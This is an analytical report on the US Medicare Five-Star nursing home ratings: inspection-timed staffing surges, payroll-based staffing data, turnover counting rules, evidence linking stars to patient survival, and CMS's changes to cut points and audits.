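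Staffing rose in the week before an inspection, peaked during the inspection week and then dropped, according to HealthDay (2019). A home could therefore report those two weeks accurately and still give a misleading picture of its year, so it doesn't follow that 70 percent of homes lied. In Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019), Grabowski attributed the lower payroll figures to both the change of source and the rise in staffing around inspections. CMS also discouraged comparing the two systems because they had different rules for recording hours.

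Williams, Zheng and White (2019), in *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes*, also used payroll data to show that total nursing hours per resident were about 17 percent lower at weekends than on weekdays, and registered nurses' hours were 38 percent lower. About 20 percent of homes had at least one weekend day in a quarter with no registered nurse, and 8 percent had at least one such weekday. An average hides much of this, because a home that provides 4.0 hours per resident on weekdays and 17 percent less at weekends still averages 3.8. Kaiser Health News found that on the worst-staffed days at an average home, each worker cared for nearly twice as many residents as on the best-staffed days.

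Williams and colleagues also found higher staffing in homes with better inspection and quality ratings. The three domains therefore agree to some extent when the staffing data come from payroll, so the stars are less likely to be mostly noise.

Even with payroll records, CMS must decide which workers to count. Its measure of staff turnover leaves out anyone who works fewer than 120 hours in their first 90 days. This is meant to exclude people who only cover occasional shifts, but it also excludes new employees who quit within days. Suppose a home has 50 regular nurses, of whom 15 leave during the year, and also hires 40 people who each leave after two weeks. Its turnover is 30 percent under CMS's rule, but 61 percent counting everyone.

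By 2022–2023, this rule excluded about 45 percent of newly hired nursing staff, according to Petterson, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes*. When they divided homes into ten equal groups by turnover, only 30 percent stayed in the same group once the measure included all nursing staff. Homes that used more contract workers were especially likely to look worse under the fuller measure.

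However, the fuller measure predicted residents' outcomes no better than CMS's version, and its links with poor results were almost the same across ten quality measures. Petterson and colleagues therefore give families good reason to doubt a home's exact rank on turnover, but not to think that the fuller count would identify better care. The study also doesn't suggest that homes hire short-term workers to improve their star ratings.

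### How homes respond to inspections

Inspectors arrive unannounced, but homes can still improve conditions during the inspection. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) compared staffing around inspections with the same homes' usual levels, adjusting for year, month and day of the week. Total staff hours were 5.9 percent above normal on the peak day and fell to slightly below normal the day after the inspection ended.

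Homes also admitted 9 percent fewer people on the peak day for admissions. Temporary discharges rose by 4.3 percent at their peak, mostly because residents went to hospital and later returned to the same home. Having fewer residents leaves more staff time for each one, but few people were moved. A typical home has 0.23 temporary discharges a day, so the rise amounts to about one extra discharge per 100 homes on the peak day.

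In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) suggest that homes may instead call in the extra staff to help inspectors with tours and interviews. Either way, inspectors see a better-staffed home than residents usually have. Chen and Dillender found larger staffing increases at for-profit homes and homes with poor earlier ratings, so inspections probably make weak homes look closer to strong ones than they are.

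The surge has little effect on staffing stars based on payroll, because a 6 percent increase for five days raises the average for a 91-day quarter by about 0.3 percent.

Homes also adjust their effort over a much longer period, because they can roughly predict when inspectors will come. Gandhi and colleagues found that 74 percent of inspections took place 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. Their index of effort, which combined staffing with the use of restraints and antipsychotics, declined over the 20 weeks after an inspection, when inspectors might return to check on problems. It then stayed low until the next inspection became likely.

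Residents' survival followed the same cycle. A one-standard-deviation increase in effort was associated with 5.4 percent lower mortality, and changes in how sick the residents were did not explain the pattern. The homes were therefore improving care before inspections, but too few kept it up between visits.

Gandhi and colleagues then used a model of homes' behaviour to simulate other schedules with the same number of inspections. In the table, 0 percent information means the regulator knows no more than it would without inspections, and 100 percent means it knows a home's current quality exactly.

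| Timing of inspections | Lives saved per year compared with no inspections | Regulator's average information about quality |
|---|---|---|
| Current pattern | 886 | 56.3% |
| Equal chance every week | 978 | 54.8% |
| Fixed, known date | 771 | 56.3% |

Unpredictable timing saves more lives in the model because a moderate risk of inspection already prompts much of the extra effort from homes, and doubling the risk does not double that effort. Spreading the risk over the year therefore works better than concentrating it in a few months. However, some homes go longer without a visit, so the regulator's information about them is more out of date. These results are simulated, and no state has tried the schedule, but the loss of information is small enough that less predictable visits seem worthwhile.

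### Complaint investigations as a check

Complaint investigations offer another way to see how homes perform when they haven't prepared for an inspection, because someone can complain at any time of year. Peterson and Bowblis (2023), in *Assessment of Consumer Complaint Investigation Scores, Recertification Survey Scores*, used data up to November 2017 to split the inspection ratings of 15,499 homes into two star ratings, one based on regular inspections and the other on complaint investigations.

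Only 30.9 percent of homes got the same number of stars from regular inspections and from complaints, and about 71 percent were within one star. Chance alone would produce a match for about 19 percent, given how many homes were at each level. The two sources agree somewhat, but one is a poor substitute for the other. About 2 percent of homes, or more than 300, had four or five stars from regular inspections but only one from complaints. Preparation for regular inspections could explain some of these cases, though a complaint investigation covers a narrower set of problems and may depend on a single event.

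CMS's combined rating mostly reflected the regular inspections. These inspections contributed an average of 42.5 points to a home's inspection score, while complaint investigations contributed only 2.3. A family looking at the combined rating could easily miss a poor complaint record.

A clean complaint record is harder to interpret. About a quarter of homes had no violations from complaint investigations. Peterson and Bowblis point out that residents of these homes may be satisfied, may not know how to complain or may fear retaliation. State agencies may also fail to confirm complaints that are true. If CMS gave complaints much more weight, it would reward homes that discouraged people from making them.

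Complaints now play a larger part in inspections. One in four violations in the latest round were found because of complaints, according to KFF's *A Closer Look at Deficiencies in Nursing Homes* (2026), and the federal government has given complaint inspections priority over routine ones. By mid-2026, 13 percent of homes had gone more than about 15 months without a routine inspection. CMS also planned fewer visits by its own staff to check state inspectors' work, so their errors may be harder to find.

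## Whether higher star ratings still predict better care

Homes leave falls out of their reports and add false diagnoses, but a five-star home could still be safer than a one-star home. To find out, researchers need outcomes that homes do not report themselves. Deaths are the clearest of these, because Medicare records them in its enrolment data and they did not count toward the stars in the years studied.

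A simple comparison of death rates would mislead, because different patients choose different homes. Cornell, Grabowski and colleagues (2019), in *Do Report Cards Predict Future Quality?*, compared people from the same ZIP code. Of those who entered homes rated below the local median, 18.7 percent had a dementia other than Alzheimer's disease, compared with 15.6 percent of those who entered homes rated above it. Highly rated homes may therefore look good because their patients arrive healthier. They could also look worse than they are, because hospitals pay a penalty when too many patients return and may send their riskiest patients to the best-rated homes.

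### Using distance to compare similar patients

Cornell and colleagues studied 1.28 million Medicare patients who went from a hospital to a nursing home between January 2012 and June 2013 and had not lived in one during the previous year. Patients tend to choose a nearby home. Ratings also change often, and 12,080 of the 15,166 homes in the study had their overall rating change at least once in those 18 months.

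Suppose the home closest to a neighbourhood rises from three stars to five in April. A patient who leaves hospital in May is then more likely to enter a five-star home than a neighbour who left in March, although neither is healthier than the other. The researchers used such changes in three steps:

1. For every ZIP code and month, they measured the distance to the nearest home at each of the five star levels.
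2. They used those five distances to predict the rating of the home that each patient would enter.
3. They compared patients from the same ZIP code in different months, to see whether fewer died when the predicted rating was higher.

The method works only if the distances affect patients solely through the choice of nursing home. Patients who left hospital when a five-star home was unusually close looked almost identical to those who left when one was unusually far. Cornell and colleagues also examined 3.6 million patients who went straight home from hospital, for whom the ratings of nearby nursing homes should not matter, and found no detectable link between the distances and deaths.

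Each extra star reduced the death rate within 180 days by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 21.4 percent. The next table compares homes at each level with one-star homes.

| Overall stars | Deaths within 30 days | Deaths within 180 days | Nursing home stays over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.4 points (not significant) | −2.5 points |
| 3 | −1.4 points | −2.8 points | −3.2 points |
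| 4 | −2.1 points | −3.8 points | −3.8 points |
| 5 | −2.0 points | −4.5 points | −4.3 points |
| Average for all patients | 7.1% | 21.4% | 15.5% |

For every 1,000 patients, about 45 more would survive six months in five-star homes than in one-star homes. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 18 to 71, so it is fairly certain that there is a benefit but less certain how large it is.

These ratings predate CMS's use of payroll data for the staffing stars. The share of five-star homes rose from 16 to 22 percent during the study, although the cut points did not change. If homes had gained stars only through paperwork, the patients those stars attracted would have received the same care as before and survived no more often. Some stars may still have been inflated, in which case the estimate would understate the effect of an earned star.

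If the stars track quality, fewer of a home's patients should die when its rating is higher. But a direct comparison of patients who entered the same home at different times showed almost no difference in deaths, 0.07 points per star. When Cornell and colleagues combined this same-home comparison with the distance method, the estimate was again 1.2 points. They argue that a home attracts different patients as its rating changes, which distorts the direct comparison. However, the recorded characteristics of a home's patients hardly changed with its rating, so this explanation depends on differences that the records missed.

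The benefit also appeared only among urban patients, at 1.9 points per star. For the 226,000 rural patients, the estimate was close to zero. The method measures the effect on patients newly arrived from hospital whose choice of home depends on distance, so it doesn't show how well the ratings predict care for people who have lived in a home for years.

### Returns to hospital

Cornell and colleagues also say in their summary that patients in higher-rated homes return to hospital less often, but the evidence for this is weaker. In their preferred model, an extra star lowered the chance of a hospital stay within 30 days by 0.5 percentage points, from an average of 17.7 percent, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The version that held the home constant gave a slightly larger, statistically significant effect.

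Star ratings may once have predicted hospital stays better. Ryskina, Konetzka and Werner (2018), in *Association Between 5-Star Nursing Home Report Card Ratings and Potentially Preventable Hospitalizations*, used records of 5.2 million patients from 2007 to 2010 and calculated the overall ratings homes would have had before CMS began publishing them. They counted hospital stays for conditions that good care can often prevent or treat on site, such as dehydration and pneumonia. Before publication, homes with more stars consistently had fewer of these stays. After publication, the link weakened slightly, mainly for short-stay patients.

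Frankel and Kartik's model predicts this kind of decline when more depends on a rating. The share of homes with four or five stars also rose, from 37 percent in 2009 to 54 percent in 2014. But Ryskina and colleagues could not rule out that hospitals had started sending sicker patients to the homes with the most stars, which would have led to more hospital stays from those homes even without gaming.

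Fuller, Goldfield and colleagues (2019), in *Nursing Home Compare Star Rankings*, examined 439,011 long-term residents in 2010 and 2011. They found that the main reasons for preventable hospital admissions and emergency visits, such as blood infections, pneumonia and confusion, were not among the nursing home measures CMS used at the time. CMS added hospital readmissions and emergency visits to the rating in 2016, so studies of earlier years may understate how well today's stars predict them.

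### Falls, infections and medication errors

Brauner, Werner, Shippee and colleagues (2018) reached a less favourable verdict in *Does Nursing Home Compare reflect patient safety in nursing homes?* They compared the stars with six measures of safety, using data on 15,652 homes from early 2017, as Carroll reported for Reuters Health. If the stars were a good guide to safety, harm would have been steadily rarer at each higher rating.

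Residents suffered the most harm at one-star homes and the least at five-star homes, but harm did not differ meaningfully among homes with two to four stars, according to Healthcare Economist's *How good is Nursing Home Compare?* (2018), a summary of the research. The link between ratings and harm was strongest for pressure sores among long-stay residents and very weak for urinary tract infections in the same group.

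However, four of the six measures came from the homes' own assessments, and the other two from inspectors' citations for medication errors. The test therefore compared the stars mostly with the kind of self-reported data that is in doubt. By contrast, the inspector general used hospital bills to count serious falls and did find more of them at lower-rated homes.

Konetzka, the senior author, told Carroll that falls, infections and pressure sores appear on the website but "don't play a large role" in the overall stars. A weak link between the overall rating and any one of these harms is therefore unsurprising.

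### COVID-19 cases and deaths

In *Demystifying Quality Metrics and Unveiling the True Measure of Quality of Care*, Bharadwaj and Ali (2026) reviewed earlier studies of star ratings and COVID-19 outcomes in nursing homes. Most found no meaningful link between a home's overall rating and its outcomes, and most that looked at staffing or inspection stars separately found no clear link either.

These results limit what families can learn from the rating, but they don't contradict the findings on survival after a hospital stay. Whether the virus got into a home depended partly on how widely it was spreading nearby. Weak infection control was also so common before the pandemic that it does little to distinguish one home from another. Bharadwaj and Ali cite a GAO report in which 82 percent of homes had at least one infection-control citation between 2013 and 2017.

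Bharadwaj and Ali analyzed 15,416 nursing homes from May 2020 to June 2023, comparing the inspection, staffing and quality stars with weekly infections among residents and staff, and with deaths. They found no clear relationship and called the rating "an unreliable performance measure".

That conclusion goes further than the method allows. The model already contained eight summary scores, built from 30 of the measures that had predicted COVID-19 outcomes, including staffing hours and inspection findings. Suppose a home hires three nurses, gains a staffing star and has fewer infections. If the model already accounts for the nurses' hours, the star adds nothing to its predictions, even though it would have helped a family choose the safer home. The analysis tests whether the stars add information for someone who has all the underlying data, and few families have that data.

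With those scores held constant, homes with more inspection stars had slightly more infections among residents and staff. Homes with more quality stars had slightly fewer infections among residents but slightly more among staff. The largest association was between staffing stars and deaths, but the article reports it as positive in the text and negative in the table, so readers cannot tell whether homes with more staffing stars had more deaths or fewer.

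The measures underlying the star ratings gave a clearer picture. Homes with more inspection citations had more infections. Homes with more nursing hours also had worse outcomes, but Bharadwaj and Ali used total weekly hours instead of hours per resident, so this may reflect the size of the home.

### Residents' and families' opinions

Surveys of residents and families offer another check that doesn't rely on homes' own reports. Kwon and Bowblis (2023), in *How Is the Nursing Home Quality of Care Aligned*, compared satisfaction with star ratings at 701 Ohio homes. Homes with more satisfied residents were more likely to have four or five stars overall, on inspections, and on quality measures. Homes with more satisfied families tended to have better overall and inspection ratings, but the researchers reported no such link for quality measures.

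Other researchers have found less agreement. The *QI QM literature review*, which covers 34 studies, reports that the stars correlated only minimally with residents' or families' ratings and did not adequately reflect quality of life. Families may also notice different things. A physician who commented on Brauner and colleagues' work told Carroll that people want to know whether residents are happy and alert, whether the place smells clean and how staff treat residents. A home could do well on all of these and still have too few registered nurses to notice an infection early.

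### How families respond to the stars

Families use the rating, which gives homes a reason to inflate it. CMS had published the detailed measures on its website for six years before the stars appeared, with little effect on people's choices. Werner, Konetzka and Polsky (2016), in *Changes in Consumer Demand Following Public Reporting of Summary Quality Ratings*, could therefore study the effect of the summary itself, using 2.3 million admissions to more than 16,000 homes between 2005 and 2010.

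The researchers also worked out each home's stars for the years before publication, to allow for families who already knew which homes were good. Even so, once CMS published the stars, one-star homes lost market share and five-star homes gained it, while the share of homes in between changed relatively little. But because every home got its rating at the same time, there were no unrated homes for comparison.

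In *Consumer Response To Composite Ratings Of Nursing Home Quality* (2019), Perraillon, Konetzka and colleagues compared homes on either side of the cutoff between two star ratings. In December 2008, a home that ranked 32nd out of 100 in its state's inspections could get four stars and one that ranked 35th could get three, although inspectors had found nearly the same problems at both. Any difference in admissions over the next six months should therefore come from the extra star.

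| Step in overall stars | Change in admissions, all homes near the cut point | Change in admissions, homes less than 95% full |
|---|---|---|
| One to two | −0.7% (not significant) | −3.1% |
| Two to three | +3.6% | +7.1% |
| Three to four | +4.7% | +4.9% |
| Four to five | +2.1% | +4.5% |

For a home with 180 admissions a year, a fourth star would add about nine. The exact size of the increase is uncertain, because the estimates fell below 2 percent when Perraillon and colleagues included homes up to six percentile points from the cut points. Homes across that wider range are less alike, so the narrower comparison is more convincing.

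Gaining a second star did not increase a nursing home's admissions. Perraillon and colleagues suggest that families may see little difference between one-star and two-star homes. Many residents of these homes also depend on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and may have less access to the ratings. Cornell and colleagues estimated that two-star homes had barely fewer deaths than one-star homes, so ignoring the second star may have done patients little harm.

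Families respond to the published star rating whether a home earned it through better care or false entries. Cornell and colleagues suggest requiring hospitals to show patients the ratings before discharge, which could save lives if the stars remain as informative as they were in 2012 and 2013. The requirement would also increase the reward for inflating ratings, so adopting it would strengthen CMS's case for audits.

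### Which domains carry the information

The evidence is strongest for inspection stars. In Ohio, they matched the views of both residents and families, and in California they tracked complaints better than overall stars did. The best support for staffing stars is indirect. Gandhi and colleagues found lower mortality when homes increased their effort, measured partly by staffing, but did not test whether staffing stars predict deaths.

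Quality stars have the weakest support as a guide on their own. In *The Quality Measures Domain in Nursing Home Compare*, Konetzka, Davila and colleagues found that homes with good scores on self-reported measures but poor inspection results still had quality deficits, so the good scores did not make up for a bad inspection. Konetzka and colleagues nevertheless concluded that quality measures should remain part of the rating.

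Nobody has shown that the overall rating predicts survival better than inspections and staffing would without the quality stars. Cornell and colleagues tested only the overall rating, which starts from the inspection stars, so much of its accuracy may come from them. Their distance method could settle whether the quality stars add anything. Two homes with three stars each for inspections and staffing get different overall ratings if one has five quality stars and the other has four. If similar patients survived equally often in both, the extra overall star would not help families predict survival.

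## What happened when the star rating's rules changed

CMS has changed the Five-Star rating several times since 2008, usually to fix a known fault. Comparing the ratings before and after each change gives some idea of whether the fix worked. But these comparisons are weak tests, because each new rule applied to every home on the same day, and CMS often changed several rules at once.

### Crowding among the quality stars

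The research firm Abt Associates, which helped design the rating, reviewed its first five years for CMS. Between January 2009 and December 2013, the share of homes with four or five quality stars rose from 34.1 to 71.0 percent, while the share with one star fell from 20.0 to 3.2 percent. By early 2015, about 80 percent of homes had four or five quality stars, according to CMS (2015).

To see whether the rating had caused the rise, Abt applied the star formula to data from the eleven months before CMS published any stars. Homes had improved less in that period, so they probably responded to the rating by improving either their care or their reporting. Abt also reasoned that if homes had only started reporting more accurately, about as many would have lost stars as gained them. Instead, 48.7 percent improved their overall rating and 23.4 percent declined. Honest correction was therefore probably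 not the main cause, but this doesn't rule out gaming, because a home trying to raise its score would correct only the errors that lowered it.

The rise also varied widely between states, although the same cut points applied nationwide. The share of homes with five quality stars went from 11.1 to 49.9 percent in California and from 7.0 to 14.6 percent in Kentucky. In the inspector general's data from a decade later, California's homes failed to report a larger share of their serious falls than homes in any other state, though their care may also have improved faster during the rise.

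### The reset of February 2015

CMS's *Nursing Home Compare "3.0"* (2015), a memo to state inspection agencies, traced the crowding to fixed cut points. Homes could see the number they had to reach and could gain stars whether or not other homes improved. McKnight's Long-Term Care News reported that CMS's chief medical officer told reporters a "vast majority" of homes had five stars. That was an exaggeration. The Record Live's *Medicare strengthens rating system for nursing homes* (2015) put the share with five quality stars at 46 percent.

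On February 20, 2015, CMS raised the cut points. The share of homes with four or five quality stars fell from about 80 to about 49 percent, and the share with one star rose from 8.5 to 13 percent. About two thirds of homes got a lower quality rating, and about one third got a lower overall rating. On the same day, CMS also added two antipsychotic measures to the quality rating and made staffing stars harder to earn, so the higher cut points don't account for all of these changes.

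The reset spread the homes across the star ratings again. A family that considered only homes with four or five quality stars would have ruled out one home in five before the reset and about half afterwards. But higher cut points cannot correct the order of the homes. If a home with 1,500 points gives worse care than one with 1,400, moving the cut point to 1,450 gives the higher rating to the home with worse care.

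Later evidence suggests that the quality stars still ranked homes poorly. In August 2016, the Center for Medicare Advocacy, which campaigns for patients, looked at homes in CMS's Special Focus programme for homes with a history of serious problems. Nearly 40 percent had four or five quality stars, not far below the 49 percent for all homes after the reset. But the programme is small (CMS counted about 90 homes in 2019), and homes enter it because of their inspection results, so its homes may have failed at things the quality measures don't cover.

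Chen and colleagues' comparison of quality stars with hospital admissions for pressure ulcers also covers years before and after the reset. The link was slightly stronger in 2017 than in 2014, but a family could hardly have noticed the difference, and CMS had added measures based on hospital claims between those years.

### Raising the cut points by half the improvement

CMS did not change the new cut points for four years. CMS's *April 2019 Improvements to Nursing Home Compare* (2019) announced another increase and a rule for later ones. Every six months, the agency would raise the quality cut points by half of the average improvement in homes' scores. If scores had improved by 2 percent, the cut points would rise by 1 percent. CMS hoped to encourage steady improvement and avoid another large reset.

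The agency also dropped the measure of physical restraints from the star rating. Restraints had become so rare that the measure no longer distinguished one home from another. CMS kept publishing the figures, so families could still see if a home started using restraints again.

*Nursing Homes' Star Ratings Significantly Impacted by New CMS Updates*, an analysis by the accounting firm CLA, counted 5,550 homes that lost overall stars after the changes of April 2019 and 2,387 that gained them. The share with five stars overall fell from 29 to 21 percent. The industry association AHCA complained that homes were losing stars although neither staffing nor care had changed, according to KFF Health News' *Neglect Unchecked*. AHCA was right that a lower rating did not mean worse care, as CMS itself had said. But the figures can't be attributed to the quality cut points alone, because CMS also changed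 the staffing cut points that month and began counting inspections it had left out for more than a year.

An example shows how the half rule works over time. Suppose that five quality stars require 1,600 points and that the average home gains 40 points every six months. One home starts at 1,500 and improves at the average rate, while another starts at 1,650 and stays there.

| Points | At the start | After three increases | After five increases |
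|---|---|---|---|
| Home that improves at the average rate | 1,500 | 1,620 | 1,700 |
| Home that stays the same | 1,650 | 1,650 | 1,650 |
| Cut point if CMS never raises it | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Cut point under the half rule | 1,600 | 1,660 | 1,700 |
| Cut point if CMS adds the full average improvement | 1,600 | 1,720 | 1,800 |

With a fixed cut point, the improving home reaches five stars by the third round. Under the half rule it needs five rounds, and the unchanged home loses its fifth star after three rounds. The rule slows saturation but does not stop it. If CMS added the full improvement, the average home would never catch up, and if all homes gave better care, they would get no credit for it.

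CMS cannot tell how much of the 40 points comes from better care, so counting half of them as progress is a reasonable compromise, but it is a poor defence against gaming. If all 40 points came from better paperwork, half of that inflation would still count as progress, and an honest home whose score had not changed would lose a star as a result.

In practice, CMS rarely applied the rule. It put the increases on hold during the COVID-19 pandemic and made the first in April 2022, according to AHCA/NCAL. A second followed in October 2022. LeadingAge (2026), an association of non-profit care providers, says homes' later performance did not allow for such increases and the next came in January 2025. CMS thus made only three known increases before July 2026, whereas a strict six-month schedule from April 2019 would have produced fourteen. Even the July 2026 increase covered 15 months of improvement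 at once, from January 2025 to April 2026, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Updates Five-Star Technical User’s Guide for July 2026 Refresh* (2026).

Crowding has returned more slowly than it built up before 2015. In the third quarter of 2023, about 55 percent of homes had four or five quality stars, according to counts in *Incorporating staffing instability in the nursing home Five-Star Staffing Composite* (Mukamel, Saliba and colleagues, 2024). Plante Moran's figure from after the July 2026 increase is only slightly higher. CMS used the rule so seldom that it can't explain much of the slower return. The agency had also replaced several measures and changed their weights, and the pandemic disrupted care during that time.

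Each increase in the cut points also leaves the scoring of individual measures unchanged. A home that already earns full points on a measure earns no more points for improving further, so higher cut points can only separate homes whose scores differ on other measures.

### From staffing forms to payroll records

Before the switch to payroll data, homes reported their staffing on forms. Abt found that after five years of ratings, the median home reported 29.3 percent more registered nurse hours but only 3.3 percent more aide hours. The staffing rating gave extra weight to registered nurses, so homes were reporting more of the hours that raised their rating. They may really have hired more nurses, but CMS had no good way to check this from the forms.

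Homes began sending payroll data in July 2016, so they had nearly two years to learn the system before it affected their ratings. By November 2018 more than 97 percent had submitted data, according to CMS (2018), and auditors could trace every entry to payroll or other records.

A home that misses the deadline for submitting the new data, or whose audit turns up significant inaccuracies, gets one star for staffing for a quarter, which takes one star off its overall rating. CMS presumes that such a home has few staff. According to LeadingAge New York, an inaccuracy is "significant" if it is large enough to change the star rating, so smaller mistakes carry no penalty. A home also got one staffing star if it reported seven or more days in a quarter without a registered nurse, a limit CMS cut to four days in 2019.

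The switch made gaming harder because CMS could now check the hours and because it measured a whole quarter instead of two weeks. The two effects are difficult to separate, since even a form that nobody could check would have been more informative if it had covered three months. Daily records also revealed understaffed days that a quarterly average could hide entirely. In 2018, 7 percent of homes fell below federal staffing requirements on at least 30 days, according to HHS OIG.

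HHS OIG's *CMS's Processes Were Not Effective in Ensuring the Accuracy of Staffing Information*, an audit published in June 2026, gives some idea of how accurate payroll reporting has become. Auditors checked 100 sampled items on registered nurses' hours in March 2024 and found unsupported hours in 45. For two more, the homes sent no records. The auditors estimated that about 42 percent of nurses had some unsupported hours, but that these made up only 5 percent of all hours reported.

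Errors were therefore common but mostly small. According to LeadingAge (2026), some homes counted meal breaks or training, and some left out hours that staff had worked. Leaving out hours lowers a home's score, which makes many of these mistakes look more like confusion than gaming. As in Frankel and Kartik's model, the harm depends on how unevenly the errors are spread across homes.

The HHS inspector general's office was right to criticise the follow-up, though, because a home that expects no follow-up check has less reason to fix its problems. The office recommended that CMS have its payroll auditor verify whether homes had corrected earlier problems, and that recommendation remains open.

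### Fewer bonus stars and no reward for missing data

In July 2022, CMS made it harder for staffing to raise the overall rating. Until then a home gained an extra overall star for four or five staffing stars, and since then it has needed five. In Mukamel and colleagues' data for 2023, 3,013 homes had four staffing stars and 1,549 had five. The old rule would have offered the bonus to 33 percent of homes, and the new one offered it to 11 percent. (Some of them could not have used it, because they already had five stars overall.)

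The revision's effect on the overall stars follows from arithmetic, but it is less clear whether the revision made them more accurate. CMS reduced the influence of its staffing data four years after making those data much harder to falsify. But the same revision added weekend staffing and staff turnover to the rating, so a home needed more than high average hours to earn five stars.

Turnover data gave homes a new way to game the ratings, because a home with high turnover could gain by not reporting it. CMS announced in its 2023 guide that, from April 2024, homes with missing or erroneous data would get the lowest possible score on the affected turnover measures.

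In the staffing rating, the three turnover measures are worth up to 130 of the 380 points, and the worst possible result on all three earns 20. Suppose a home has 150 of the other 250 points but doesn't report turnover. If a rater ignored the missing measures and scaled up the rest, the home would get 228 points. Under the 2024 rule it gets 170, the same as if it had reported the worst turnover in the country. A home therefore can't gain points by withholding its turnover data, and will usually lose some.

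An honest home with a broken payroll system gets the same 170 points, which is unfair to the home and misleading to families. CMS evidently judged that risk acceptable, since homes had been using the system for years. It also checks automatically for implausible entries. For example, it does not publish staffing levels for a home that reports more than 12 nursing hours per resident per day.

### How much the weights matter

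A rater that adds a sound measure still has to decide how many points to give it. Mukamel and colleagues simulated this choice for 13,641 homes, using a measure of staffing instability that they wanted CMS to add. The measure is the percentage of days in a quarter when a home's nursing hours per resident are at least 20 percent below its own average. Earlier research had linked greater instability to worse outcomes for residents, even among homes with similar average staffing.

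They added the new points to each home's existing score and kept the share of homes at each star level about the same. Then they varied the weight.

| Maximum points for instability | Share of the new total | Same staffing stars | Gain a star | Lose a star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7% | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| 50 | 12% | 79% | 11% | 10% |
| 100 | 21% | 59% | 22% | 19% |

With a weight of 50 points, 21 percent of homes were stable or unstable enough for their staffing stars to change, compared with 41 percent at 100 points. The homes are the same in every row, so a home's star can depend on a choice of weight that no evidence fully settles. CMS already uses all three weights for other staffing measures and could defend any of them.

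Far fewer overall ratings would change, because a change in staffing stars affects the overall rating only if it crosses the line between one and two stars or between four and five. With the 50-point weight, 1,204 homes, about 9 percent, crossed one of those lines.

The choice of weight also favours larger homes. Among homes with fewer than 50 beds, 16 percent lost a star and 5 percent gained one. Among those with 250 to 499 beds, 6 percent lost one and 18 percent gained one. Chance is probably part of the reason. If five people work a shift and one calls in sick, staffing drops by 20 percent, while a home with 50 on duty would need ten absences for the same drop. The small home's residents are short of staff that day, but the home may be no worse run than the large one.

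The simulation assumes that homes would not react to the new measure, but they might. Suppose a home provides 4.2 nursing hours per resident on 60 days of a quarter and 2.8 on the other 31. Its average is 3.72, and the 31 days count as low because they are more than 20 percent below that. If the home cut the good days to 3.8 hours, its average would drop to 3.46, and 2.8 would be less than 20 percent below it. The home would go from 34 percent low days to none by giving residents less care. It would lose points for average hours, so whether it gained points overall would depend on how the two measures were weighted. A fixed target for daily hours would avoid the problem.

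### Audits of schizophrenia diagnoses

Inspectors and claims data had shown that false schizophrenia diagnoses took residents out of the antipsychotic measure. In January 2023 CMS began to audit these diagnoses and to penalise homes that could not support them. A home that fails an audit gets a quality rating of one star for six months. CMS also hides the home's short-stay quality rating for six months and its long-stay antipsychotic figure for twelve.

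The audits take place off site and, according to LeadingAge, target homes where many residents were first diagnosed with schizophrenia after they arrived. The home has to send medical records that show how the clinician reached the diagnosis, which symptoms staff observed over time and how the clinician ruled out other conditions. A list of symptoms on a form isn't enough. The auditors judge the diagnosis, not the prescribing, so a home could correct its records, pass the next audit and keep giving residents the same drugs.

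The penalty may not deter a home that expects to cheat for a long time before being caught. Take a home with three inspection stars and three staffing stars whose false diagnoses lift it from four quality stars to five. Its overall rating rises from three to four. If CMS catches it after two years, the rating drops to two for six months. The home has had one star too many for 24 months and one too few for six, so it still gains overall. Perez-Richet and Skreta's reasoning about the cost of falsification implies that, to deter such homes, CMS would have to catch them sooner or penalise them for longer.

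The penalty has lasted longer for some homes. McKnight's (2024) reported that one provider told CMS on a call that her home still had one quality star after more than a year. A CMS official replied that the agency doesn't restore stars automatically and sometimes audits a home again first. A longer penalty is a stronger deterrent, but homes that have corrected their records need to know how to get their rating back, and families should not see an outdated penalty.

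CMS had planned to be more lenient with homes that admitted errors and skipped the audit. A consultant told McKnight's that clients who did this received the same penalty as homes that failed, and that CMS later sent letters to recheck some of them. If this was common, homes had little reason to admit errors, because they might pass the audit and would face the same penalty if they failed.

It is harder to say whether the audits reduced false diagnoses. LeadingAge could not obtain figures on how many homes CMS had audited or how many had passed, although it heard that few had. Even a reliable failure rate would mostly show that CMS had picked its targets well. Researchers would have to compare new diagnoses at audited homes with those at similar homes that CMS had not yet contacted to learn whether the audits changed behaviour.

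The published drug figures could also mislead anyone looking for an effect. When a home removes false diagnoses, those residents return to the count. In the earlier example, the home's rate would rise from 6 percent back to 20 percent with no change in prescriptions, so a successful audit would look like a sudden increase in drug use. Readers wouldn't see the increase at first, because CMS hides the figure for a year.

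### Adding claims to the antipsychotic measure

The antipsychotic measure introduced in January 2026 uses claims as well as assessments, so a home can no longer count on keeping a drug out of the rating by leaving it out of an assessment.

The size of the rise that CMS expected in the national rate suggests that the old measure missed roughly one in seven of the residents the new one counts. A rise caused by a new way of counting doesn't show that doctors prescribed more. CMS's earlier report that antipsychotic use fell by 15 percent between 2011 and the end of 2013 calls for the same caution, because homes' own assessments can show a fall either when doctors prescribe less or when staff exclude more residents.

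CMS also avoided penalising every home for the higher figures. It divided homes into ten equal groups by their results from mid-2024 to mid-2025 and awarded points by group, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Posts Updates to the Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System*. A home that had hidden more drug use than others would therefore have dropped in the ranking, as it should. It is too early to know how much this has improved the accuracy of the quality stars, and the measure is only one of fifteen.

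### Random checks of assessments

Until 2014, CMS did little or no auditing of the data behind the quality measures, according to GAO testimony in InsuranceNewsNet's *House Commerce Subcommittee Issues Testimony From GAO Director*. CMS tested on-site checks in five states that year and then expanded them, but it had no clear plans to continue beyond 2016. GAO's *Nursing Home Quality* recommended a lasting programme.

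CMS began regular random checks in 2026. Each year it selects up to 1,500 homes and compares up to ten assessments from each with the residents' medical records. The first notices were due in mid-January, according to CMS's *Data Validation Process*. The checks serve two other federal programmes, one for payment and one for quality reporting, but the star ratings use some of the same data and may benefit too.

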